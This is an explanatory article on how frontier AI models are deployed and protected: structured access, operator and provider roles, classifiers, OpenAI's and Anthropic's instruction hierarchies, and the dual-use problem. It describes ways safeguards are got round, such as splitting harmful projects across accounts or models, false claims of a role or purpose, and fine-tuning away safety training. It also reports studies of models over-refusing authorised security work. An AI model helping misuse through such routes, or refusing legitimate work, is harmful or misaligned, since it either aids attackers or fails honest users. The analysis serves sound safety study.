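# Deployment-level controls on frontier AI: access permissions, interface defaults and misuse

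## How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models, run them in data centres and sell access through apps and programming interfaces. A deployment-level control is a limit on how a company offers a model, such as who gets access, which features are on and what the company records. Safety training instead changes the model itself, teaching it to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Companies use both against misuse, which means a person using a model to cause harm or break the law. Misuse does not include harm that the model causes by its own error.

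### The model and the product

A model is a very large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights), together with the code that uses them to turn input text into output text. Companies build login pages, lists of banned customers and connections to users' email separately, around the model, and sell the result as a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that runs GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. The same model runs inside the coding tool Codex and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), inside the company's always-on assistants, called dots.

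Anthropic goes further and sells one model under two names. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, explained when announcing Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 that they are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos, which keeps its full abilities in cybersecurity and biology, is available only to a limited group. One product can also use two models. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company would block Fable's answers in high-risk areas and that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would in most cases reply instead. Whether a given model will help someone write attack code therefore depends on which product that person is using.

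### From publishing a file to selling access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it for misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. The company released a much smaller version, then larger ones in May and August. This "staged release" was meant to give people time to assess each model before the next one came out. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it published the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own examples) to produce propaganda. OpenAI's report is weak reassurance, because nobody can watch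 what people do with a downloaded copy and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently in June 2020. It kept the weights and offered access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. OpenAI (2020) wanted the income, argued that few small firms could afford to run so large a model, and expected to respond to misuse more easily if it could still adjust access after release. Developers had to pass a review before their applications went live. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, later named this practice "structured access". *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled interaction that prevents people from using a system harmfully and from escaping the limits by modifying or reproducing the system. GPT-2's release did not meet this definition, since anyone with the file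 could alter the model. Shevlane argues against releasing only some of the information about a model because users would have either too little to run it at all or enough to run it for any purpose.

The strongest closed models of late 2026, meaning those whose developers keep the weights, all reach the public this way. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations and promised it within days to paying ChatGPT users and to customers of its own API, Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock. Each stage now adds a group of customers rather than releasing a larger model, and the company can reverse it. This control is useful against misuse. OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If those groups had held the weights, they could have kept running the models on their own hardware.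 The episode shows that a provider can cut users off, but it doesn't show where those users went next.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a small software firm sells a coding assistant built on GPT-6 Astra. A customer pastes in some code and asks whether it has security holes. The firm is an operator, meaning a business or developer that builds a product on someone else's model and sets instructions for it. OpenAI, which runs the model, is the provider.

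The account check comes first and happens twice. The customer logs in to the firm's product, and the firm's software then sends the firm's own credentials to OpenAI, which may know nothing about the customer. Those credentials determine what the firm can access. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, using the specialist cyber models requires an approved organisation and project, and entering the correct model name in the request is not enough.

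Next, the firm's software places the firm's standing instructions ahead of the customer's question. These might tell the model to discuss only programming. OpenAI trains its models to rank such instructions above whatever the user types, and reports 99.99% robustness for Astra on tests in which a user tries to override them. These tests don't measure whether the firm's instructions are sensible.

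The request then passes through a classifier, a separate automated filter that labels requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Some classifiers analyze the text, while others analyze the model's internal activity as it processes the text. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), classifiers of the second type, along with wider testing, made the safeguards on the earlier GPT-5.6 more robust.

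The trained model then answers or refuses. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts that people or programs write to get around refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary customers do not write such prompts, so the remaining 8.5% does not estimate the failure rate in daily use. But a determined attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the model would refuse all of ten attempts with probability 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%, leaving a 59% chance that at least one gets through. Real attempts are not independent, and getting past a refusal does not guarantee useful help, so the true number could be much lower or higher. Because repeated attempts can get through, no provider relies on the model's refusals alone.

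An output classifier can check the answer before the user sees it. If a user looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the text while it runs more checks. If the answer fails them, the user sees none of it.

The coding assistant may also be an agent, a model that acts through tools, for example by running code, browsing or sending email. The model proposes a command, and in this example the firm's software carries it out. The result goes back to the model, which may propose another command, so one question from the customer can lead to many actions. Because its software runs the commands, the firm chooses the permissions. A permission is a standing grant that lets a user or a model do something without asking again. For sensitive security work, OpenAI advises operators to compare every proposed action with the agreed scope, hold doubtful ones for human review, and block all actions if the review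 system is down. OpenAI's own API safeguards do not perform these checks for the operator.

The last step is storing records of users' traffic. Some misuse is not visible in any single request. According to VKTR, a trade site, Anthropic keeps records of Fable 5 traffic partly to catch jailbreaks that unfold over several requests. Providers differ in how long they keep such records and which customers they make exceptions for.

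The provider and the operator depend on each other to stop misuse. For example, an operator can attach a "safety identifier" to every request, a code that identifies the individual customer without revealing their name. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them, so by default requests carry none. If one customer of the coding assistant then trips the cybersecurity safeguards often enough, OpenAI may suspend the whole firm because it cannot tell the customers apart. With identifiers, OpenAI can block only that customer, but only the firm can stop them from opening a new account.

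### Who controls which step

The coding assistant uses the API. On other channels the same steps fall to different companies.

| Channel | Who admits the user | Who writes the instructions | Who runs classifiers | Who approves actions | Who can keep a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Provider | Provider, plus the user's preferences | Provider | User and provider | Provider |
| API | Operator (the provider admits the operator) | Operator | Provider; the operator may add more | Operator | Operator and provider |
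| Cloud provider | Operator (the cloud company admits the operator) | Operator | Model's developer and cloud company | Operator | Cloud company and, for some models, the developer |
| Intermediary | Intermediary | Intermediary's customer | Provider; the intermediary may add more | Intermediary's customer | Intermediary and provider |
| Assistant in a social network | Network | Network | Network | Network | Network |
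| Agent | Seller of the product | Seller, plus the user's task | Provider; the seller may add more | User or operator, through permissions | Seller and provider |

The cloud row covers more than one arrangement. AWS (2026) announced two routes to Claude Fable 5. Amazon Bedrock keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure and offers Amazon's guardrails. Anthropic operates the other route, the Claude Platform on AWS, and Amazon handles the billing. Two businesses with the same cloud supplier can therefore have different companies running the service. Anthropic has also begun setting rules by model instead of by channel. It classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", and AWS says Anthropic's policies on data retention, safety review and access apply to such models "wherever they're offered".

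An intermediary, such as a model router or gateway, passes its customers' requests directly to another company's model. APIYI (2026), one such service, sells GPT-6 Astra through an endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer who already uses an older model there can switch by changing one field. It warns buyers that the standard version refuses to look for vulnerabilities or write exploits. Trained refusals therefore still apply through an intermediary, and so should any classifier that the provider runs on its own servers. Account checks become weaker, because the provider sees the intermediary's account and learns about the individual user only if the intermediary shares that information.

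Social networks are at the opposite extreme. Meta has put an assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, and X has Grok. In both cases the network's owner or an affiliate also trains the model, so one group controls every step. Users already have accounts they opened for other purposes, and many never went looking for an AI model.

The same safeguard can work differently across channels. OpenAI runs a monitor that halts Astra when the model's actions appear to exceed its authority. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops.

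The provider appears in most columns of the table, which gives a few companies a lot of power. Shevlane answered that governments can regulate access, much as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. He also argued that publishing the weights would not share out this power, because users would be free to do as they liked with the software but would gain no say in what others did with it. This second point seems right, but it does not show that the companies decide well or that anyone can hold them to account. For that, Shevlane relies on governments actually regulating.

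### Other defences around the model

Companies have several further ways of reducing misuse. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, sorts them into five groups:

- Capability limitation tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering the training data.
- Behavioural alignment shapes how the model responds. Safety training belongs here.
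- Detection and intervention covers classifiers and human review, with the blocks, warnings and bans that follow from them.
- Access control governs who may use the model, which capabilities they get and what the model may touch. It includes identity checks and permissions.
- Supporting ecosystem measures help governments, companies and others to defend themselves.

Deployment-level controls are the detection and access groups together. They overlap a little with safety training, because OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when the company rates an account as higher risk. This combines a deployment-level control (the rating) with trained behaviour (the refusal). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) instead divides mitigations into data, model, system and ecosystem levels, and most deployment-level controls would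 fall under "system".

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is difficult, according to the Frontier Model Forum, because the same biological data helps with both vaccines and pathogens, and because users can restore missing knowledge by pasting it into a prompt or by fine-tuning. The Forum says developers currently rely more on measures applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably. These are the companies' own descriptions of their practice, not an independent test.

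The Forum's map leaves out organisational security, which includes protecting the weights against theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, treats weight security as a separate category. It compares twelve companies' safety policies and finds weight security in eleven and deployment mitigations in all twelve (its "deployment mitigations" are broader than deployment-level controls, since they include changes to the model). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions one such protection for weights, the encryption of Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. Everything in the table above depends on weight security, because a thief with the weights faces no account check or classifier and leaves no record with the provider. Only the safety training remains in the stolen model, and the Forum acknowledges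 that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

Defences outside AI companies do not depend on a model's weights staying secret, because they work the same whether an attacker used ChatGPT, a stolen model or no AI at all. A phishing email written with a model still has to get past the recipient's spam filter, and someone planning a mass poisoning may still need to order DNA from a laboratory that screens its orders. OpenAI made this case to a US government agency in 2024, arguing that frontier capabilities will eventually spread widely whatever any one developer decides.

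## What a request does not tell the model

Safety training can only work if the model can recognise which requests are harmful. For many requests the text does not settle the question, and some researchers conclude that safety training alone cannot prevent misuse. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether help with a task is harmful often depends on who is asking and why.
2. The request does not contain those facts.
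3. Where a request seems to contain them, the person asking wrote them and may have made them up.
4. Any rule based on content alone will therefore refuse some honest users and serve some dishonest ones.

A dual-use request is legitimate or harmful depending on who makes it and why. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, gives the example of a question about how to make fire without matches. In the study's two scenarios, the model receives the same words from a camper who wants to learn survival skills and from a person who plans to commit a crime and burn the evidence.

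### Phishing emails and divided projects

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate the problem with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. That text is not malicious, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, which would take a useful tool away from marketers and many others.

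Narayanan and Kapoor say the same of disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading stories cause far more vaccine hesitancy than false ones. A propagandist can therefore ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing afterwards. None of this requires a jailbreak, because in these cases the model is doing exactly what its developer intended. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, but even if GPT-6 Astra refused every one, it would still write the email about the deadline.

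In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) describes the dilemma as a choice between strict rules that turn away legitimate users and loose rules that help adversaries. Users can also divide a harmful project into questions that look innocent. A question about altering a virus so that it evades the immune system is plainly dangerous, but any immunology student could ask which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise. To block someone who asks only questions like the student's, a provider would have to stop answering questions about immunology. Wybitul proposes checking users' credentials before releasing answers on high-risk subjects.

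OpenAI's investigators have found this pattern in real misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts "a meaningful share of threat activity" in a grey zone, where requests to translate text, modify code or build a website could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat actors combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models at different stages, so each model receives only part of the operation. Agents have a similar gap, because their inputs may contain no proof that the person instructing them has authority over the systems they act on. OpenAI does not say how large the "meaningful share" is, so the reports show that the problem exists but not how much misuse involves it.

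### A million requests

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 dual-use requests, of which 1,000 are malicious and worded just like the rest. The model cannot tell them apart by their wording, so it can do no better than refuse at random. If it refuses half, it stops 500 malicious requests and blocks 499,500 honest ones. At any refusal rate, it blocks 999 honest requests for each malicious one it stops. A more intelligent model would do no better, because nothing in the text distinguishes the malicious requests from the honest ones.

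Suppose the provider can check a credential, such as proof of employment at a research institute. If 90% of honest requesters and 5% of malicious ones hold it, serving only holders stops 950 malicious requests and blocks 99,900 honest ones. If malicious users get better at obtaining the credential and 50% of them hold it, the check stops only 500 malicious requests, no more than random refusal did, but it blocks a fifth as many honest ones. If 90% of malicious users hold it, the check stops 100 malicious requests and blocks 99,900 honest ones, the same as refusing a tenth of all requests at random. The check is useful only if honest users are more likely than malicious ones to hold the credential.

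| Rule (invented figures) | Malicious requests stopped | Honest requests blocked | Honest blocked per malicious stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse half at random | 500 | 499,500 | 999 |
| Refuse everything | 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 |
| Serve credential holders; 5% of malicious users hold one | 950 | 99,900 | about 105 |
| Serve credential holders; 50% of malicious users hold one | 500 | 99,900 | about 200 |
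| Serve credential holders; 90% of malicious users hold one | 100 | 99,900 | 999 |
| Refuse on wording that slightly betrays purpose | 800 | 99,900 | about 125 |

The last row drops the assumption that malicious requests are worded like the rest. Suppose the phrasing lets the model refuse 80% of malicious requests and only 10% of honest ones. The model then does nearly as well as the provider with the better credential check, without asking anyone for documents. So the argument against relying on safety training depends heavily on how much of a person's purpose shows in the text, and on whether it would still show once malicious users had learned which phrasings models refuse.

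### When refusing everyone makes sense

Some content is harmful whoever asks for it. Narayanan and Kapoor exempt sexual images of children from their argument for this reason, and they also exempt copyrighted text that a model has memorised. A model can refuse to produce either without information about the user.

Narayanan and Kapoor listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. A model can reliably refuse such images only by refusing all intimate images. They consider that a worthwhile trade, and many developers make it. People lose much less when a model won't draw nudes than they would if it wouldn't write emails.

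This concession shows that the fourth step of the argument is too strong. If a model reliably refuses every request in a category, it helps no dishonest users in that category. It also turns away the honest ones, and how much that matters depends on the category. In the invented example, refusing everything stops all 1,000 malicious requests and blocks 999,000 honest ones. A provider might accept that for a narrow set of questions about enhancing pathogens, where a single malicious success could kill many people, but it would never do so for emails. Safety training can teach a model to apply a blanket rule like this without knowing anything about the user.

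In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the essay, Cullen O'Keefe similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The exceptions in the original essay support this. Narayanan and Kapoor also say outright that aligning models (training them to behave as intended) is not useless, but that safety has to be much broader.

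### Judging the answer instead of the person

OpenAI has tried to work around the missing facts by changing what it trains models to judge. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, its researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) begin with a failure of o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. They asked o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two ways. It fully answered the version phrased like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Anyone who was refused could have obtained the details by rewording the question.

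Their alternative, "safe-completion" training, scores the answer on how well it keeps to the safety policy (*s*) and how helpful it is (*h*). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because its helpfulness score is low. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that stays within the policy. For a dual-use question, that often means general information without operational detail.

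On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on the dual-use prompts. But GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so the training may not explain the whole difference. Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The method itself seems to have improved safety slightly and helpfulness much more. This is good evidence that training can ease the dilemma, although OpenAI was testing its own method.

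GPT-5 gives a licensed fireworks technician who asks for ignition details the same general guidance as everyone else, and advises consulting the manufacturer's data. OpenAI now limits how much detail the model gives instead of trying to distinguish between types of users, but the dilemma remains because some honest users need the details.

Models also apply the second line inconsistently. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 tasks in benign, dual-use and malicious versions, with four paraphrases of each dual-use version, and gave them to 20 models. On average, a model's answers were safe across all five dual-use wordings for only 53% of tasks. They were unsafe across all five for 21%, and for the remaining 25% the result changed with the wording. Graders judged 58% of high-level answers to the original question unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. They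 judged only 19% unsafe when the model first turned the question into a safer task and then answered that task concretely.

An AI model graded the answers in this study, and in a check against human annotators it tended to rate the harm in dual-use answers lower than they did. Human graders might therefore have found more unsafe answers. The prompts were also synthetic, so the percentages do not measure how often real users get unsafe answers.

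Missing context does not explain many of these failures. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, often chose a limited answer or a refusal. They could recognise the risk from the prompt alone but had not acted on it. Better training could plausibly fix that, but it cannot give a model the contents of an email attachment it never sees.

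### Working out the purpose

A more capable model might infer a user's purpose from clues that a weaker one misses. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) found that larger models generally understood users' intent better than smaller ones, though models still often reacted to superficial differences in phrasing. It left newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to future research. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that they refused openly stated harmful goals far more reliably than harmful goals they had to infer. More reasoning effort narrowed the gap but did not close it.

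The effect of extra reasoning suggests that models can improve on their present level. If a user puts all the pieces of a harmful project into one long session, the session contains the evidence, and future models may get much better at putting it together. But better reasoning can't recover the missing information when a careful adversary splits five innocent-looking questions across five accounts or five companies' models, because each model then receives only one question at a time, without the others.

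### Taking the user's word

Users can state the missing facts themselves. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested what happens when honest users do this. They collected 398 questions that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as a marketing student's question about impersonating a celebrity on social media. For each question, they wrote a checklist of the harmless information the user needed, then measured how much of it 14 models supplied.

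In their first answers, the models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of that information. When users included their purpose with the same question, the models supplied between 25.1% and 72.1%. For 13 of the 14 models, users who explained themselves over several turns got more of it than users who stated their purpose at the start. Users who only complained or rephrased the question got much less. These results suggest that models respond much more to reasons than to persistence.

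Every user in the study was honest, however, because the researchers built each conversation around a benign purpose. The experiment shows that models act on what users say about themselves, but it does not test whether they can spot a lie. A fraudster can type the same sentence about a marketing course. The results also don't show that the fraudster would get dangerous information, because the researchers had removed anything that could enable misuse from the checklists.

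The harmfulness score is a better guide to that danger. Zheng and colleagues rated the worst answer in each conversation from 1 to 5 and counted 4 and above as harmful. When users explained themselves, the average rose from 1.5 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of the increase comes from conversation length alone, because Qwen's score also rose to 3.3 when users offered no explanation. The large difference between the two models suggests that a developer's choices, probably including how it trains the model, strongly affect how much harmful help a model gives when it accepts a user's explanation.

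Other models have refused requests more often when users explained them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All of the students were doing authorised defensive work. The models refused 12.2% of their prompts overall, and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned their authorisation, for example by saying that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of prompts in which they did not.

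Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the difference. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompts to remove the mention, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance if models sometimes answer on a second attempt what they refused on the first. The researchers also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well behave differently. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers often pose as security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat claims of authorisation as a trick.

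The two studies found opposite reactions, and both fit the third step of the argument. A developer can train a model to be trusting or suspicious, but a true claim and a false one can use exactly the same words, so a trusting model helps liars and a suspicious one penalises people for telling the truth.

Text the requester wrote can still be good evidence if it would be hard to fake. *Open problems with Claude's constitution*, an essay on Anthropic's principles for its Claude models, considers a user who claims to be a nurse. The claim deserves little trust in a first message, but may deserve more after a long chat history in which the person credibly comes across as a nurse. The essay adds that the rule for deciding whom to trust has to work even when users know it. Few casual liars will spend months asking ordinary nursing questions to get one dangerous answer, but a well-funded group might,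 or it might buy a nurse's account. The third step is therefore strong for a single message and weaker for a long record. The model sees a long record only if the product stores it and passes it on, which is not determined by safety training.

### The same model in different products

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about testing in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write a deployed system's behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*). *M* is the model's weights. *S* is everything built around the model, including its instructions, memory, tools and interface. *C* is the setting, meaning the users, the task and the oversight. A test of *M* alone cannot reveal *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference. They give the example of two medical products that no test of the weights could tell apart,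 because both run the same model. Asked about a drug interaction, one answers straight away, while the other first asks about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies.

Two trained coders checked what 16 well-known AI benchmarks measure. None measured whether a system helps its user check an answer, and only one measured, even partially, whether users can steer how the system reaches its answer.

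The researchers also ran an experiment in which they gave 15 medical, legal and technical prompts to three models under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. One set was for a plain chatbot. The others instructed the model to ask clarifying questions first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its assumptions and uncertainties and suggest ways to check the answer. Coders scored each transcript from 0 to 2 without knowing which instructions had produced it. Under the last set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users check its answers rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets. Llama 4 Scout did best on this measure as a plain chatbot.

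Changing only the instructions can greatly change one model's behaviour and leave another's unchanged. This supports the claim that nobody can judge a product by testing its model alone. It is also evidence against assuming that a product's design can make up for any model's weaknesses, since the design had no effect on GPT-4o. The experiment was small and did not measure misuse, so it does not directly show whether a different set-up would stop a malicious user.

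The medical example also differs from misuse in the user's motive. A product can ask for missing facts, and a patient who wants safe treatment has good reason to answer truthfully, but a fraudster would have good reason to lie about their purpose. Clarifying questions are therefore more useful for preventing a model's accidental errors than for preventing misuse.

### How far the argument reaches

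When honest and malicious requests look the same, safety training can change how many requests a model refuses but cannot teach it which ones to refuse. This limit applies to many everyday tasks, such as writing emails, translating and building websites.

A deployment-level classifier that reads only the request and the answer lacks the same facts as the model. Wybitul makes this objection to current filters. The argument therefore supports only controls that use information from outside the conversation, such as a checked credential or an account's record over time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an analyst reviewing an account with hundreds of queries has far more information than a model judging one query, and that a disinformation campaign already running on social media is itself evidence of intent. OpenAI also says it looks for patterns of behaviour across interactions. Narayanan and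 Kapoor put most of their trust in defences outside AI companies, such as email scanners.

Even if the argument is right, safety training can still enforce blanket refusals, stop people who state a harmful purpose and limit the detail that everyone else receives. The argument also leaves open whether checking credentials would work. In the invented example, the check stopped 950 malicious requests only because 95% of malicious users had failed to get a credential. A real provider would have to find out how hard its own credential is to obtain, borrow or steal.

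## Interfaces that trust whoever is using them

Few products check credentials as the provider in the invented example did. Most let people describe themselves and then act on the description. A trust-assuming interface changes what it does based on what its user says or supplies, such as a stated purpose or role, before anyone has verified it. A website that admits anyone who ticks "I am over 18" is trust-assuming, but a login page is not, because it compares the password with a stored record.

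OpenAI openly trusts its users by default. Its *Usage policies* (2026) state, "We assume the very best of our users", and warn that people who break the rules may lose access. The company took the same approach in its first Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In an example from *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a user who claims to own a shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI wanted the model to take the claim at face value and answer. If the user turned out to be a thief, OpenAI would treat that as misuse by the user and act against the account.

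### Permissive models and security bugs

A trust-assuming interface differs from a permissive model in how it responds to a user who states no role. The two are easy to confuse because both will help the thief.

| | No role given | Real shopkeeper | Thief posing as a shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive model | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Trust-assuming interface | Declines | Answers | Answers |
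| Interface that checks the role | Declines | Answers | Declines |

A permissive model would help a thief who told the truth, and more safety training could fix that. When an interface assumes its users are trustworthy, the thief gets the answer by posing as a shopkeeper. More safety training might make the model more suspicious, but it would then turn away real shopkeepers too.

A trust-assuming interface works as its designers intended, and anyone can learn how to use it from the documentation. Closing it therefore removes a feature that honest customers rely on. Engineers can usually fix a security bug without taking anything away from those customers, because the bug makes the system do something its designers did not intend, such as letting one customer use another's credentials. The distinction is less clear when designers offer a feature for one purpose and customers discover that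 it also weakens the model's refusals.

### One model in a chat app and an API

The same model can behave differently in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API, because OpenAI controls much more of the system around it in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 by changing the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT places ahead of every conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router inside ChatGPT that moves a conversation to a different model when the user shows signs of acute distress.

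A developer who uses the API chooses the model and writes the instructions. The developer's app has no router for distressed users unless the developer builds one. The developer can also keep using models that have been removed from ChatGPT. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, records that the company retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October but left API access unchanged. Older models are probably easier to jailbreak, since GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's jailbreak tests.

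For most behaviour short of the firm prohibitions, the API lets developers make choices that OpenAI makes itself in ChatGPT. The API is stricter in at least one way, though. A task that OpenAI's monitor halts can sometimes resume in ChatGPT but not through the API.

### Provider, operator and user

A model that takes instructions from several parties needs a rule for resolving conflicts between those instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec assigns every instruction a level of authority. OpenAI set the present order of these levels in September 2025, when it placed the top level above its own system messages. It revised the document again on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order essentially unchanged.

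| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec alone | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI | Neither operators nor users |
| Developer | The operator, within OpenAI's limits | OpenAI's higher-level rules |
| User | The person using the product, or a default in the Spec | The operator, or the user by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec | Operators and users, even by implication |

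OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a hard rule, which no operator can lift, against helping a user make a bomb. The default against abuse is weak, so the model should generally play along when a user asks to be insulted for fun.

The level OpenAI assigns to a rule therefore matters as much as its wording. In the October revision, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects (the unintended results of a model's actions) from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he consulted an AI model and noted its assessment that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

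Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises a division of roles in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. However, Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic ranks the parties in much the same way. It published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions a new employee would follow without hearing the reasons. Claude should consider whether an instruction makes sense for a legitimate business, and should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and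 Anthropic's emphasis on character. When an operator makes an unusual claim, Claude's response may depend more on judgement and be harder to predict than that of OpenAI's models.

Both companies' rankings determine whose instruction prevails, but not whether an operator's statements are true. If an operator writes that all its users are adults, its high rank gives that statement priority over users' requests, even though no one has checked the users' ages.

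### Writing the instructions

Operators use standing instructions mainly for ordinary, legitimate reasons. A bank wants its assistant to discuss banking, and a school wants explanations at the right reading level. Instructions can also reduce misuse by narrowing what a product will do. Databricks, a data company that offers OpenAI's models to its own customers, requires such limits in its *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements*. Customers must restrict chat applications to a topic or to supplied material, so that people cannot ask the model unrestricted general questions.

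The provider trusts here that the operator has described its product and users truthfully and has written sensible instructions. OpenAI once checked more of this by reviewing applications before launch. Developers filled in a form, and OpenAI typically answered within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. In February 2021, it clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts.

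OpenAI then loosened the process. According to the changelog to its usage policies, from October 2022 developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval, and from November 2022 they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI said it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. For this power, the long-term trend has been to trust developers more at the start and check them more afterwards, relying on written prohibitions in the meantime.

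### Changing the default behaviour

A default is what a product does when nobody changes a setting. Many of a model's defaults suit the general public but annoy specialists. A crime novelist may want graphic violence, and a debating club may want a one-sided speech with no balancing paragraph. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI presents these defaults as part of giving people as much freedom as safety allows.

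When an operator changes a model's defaults, the provider trusts that the operator has a good reason and that the people who will see the results are the intended audience. Anthropic limits the danger through its constitution, which instructs Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour than with instructions that make it more conservative. This is sensible because a person gains nothing by lying to get a more cautious model, so there is little reason to doubt them.

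Some defaults are set outside the model, in the classifiers and monitoring around it, and a provider can require approval before a customer changes them. For the models Azure sells, Microsoft's *Limited access* restricts modified content filters and modified abuse monitoring to customers that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible programme, and even these customers must apply. A novelist with an ordinary account can ask the model for a bloodier scene but cannot have Microsoft relax the filter that checks the output.

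An operator can change the model's behaviour by typing a sentence into its instructions, but can change the filters only with the provider's approval. Where the filters work, the operator gains less from putting a false statement in the instructions.

### Supplying the start of the answer

Some APIs let a developer write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Honest developers have used this to start answers in a fixed format that other software can read, to keep a fictional character's voice consistent, or to resume an answer that was cut off. The provider trusts developers to use it for purposes like these.

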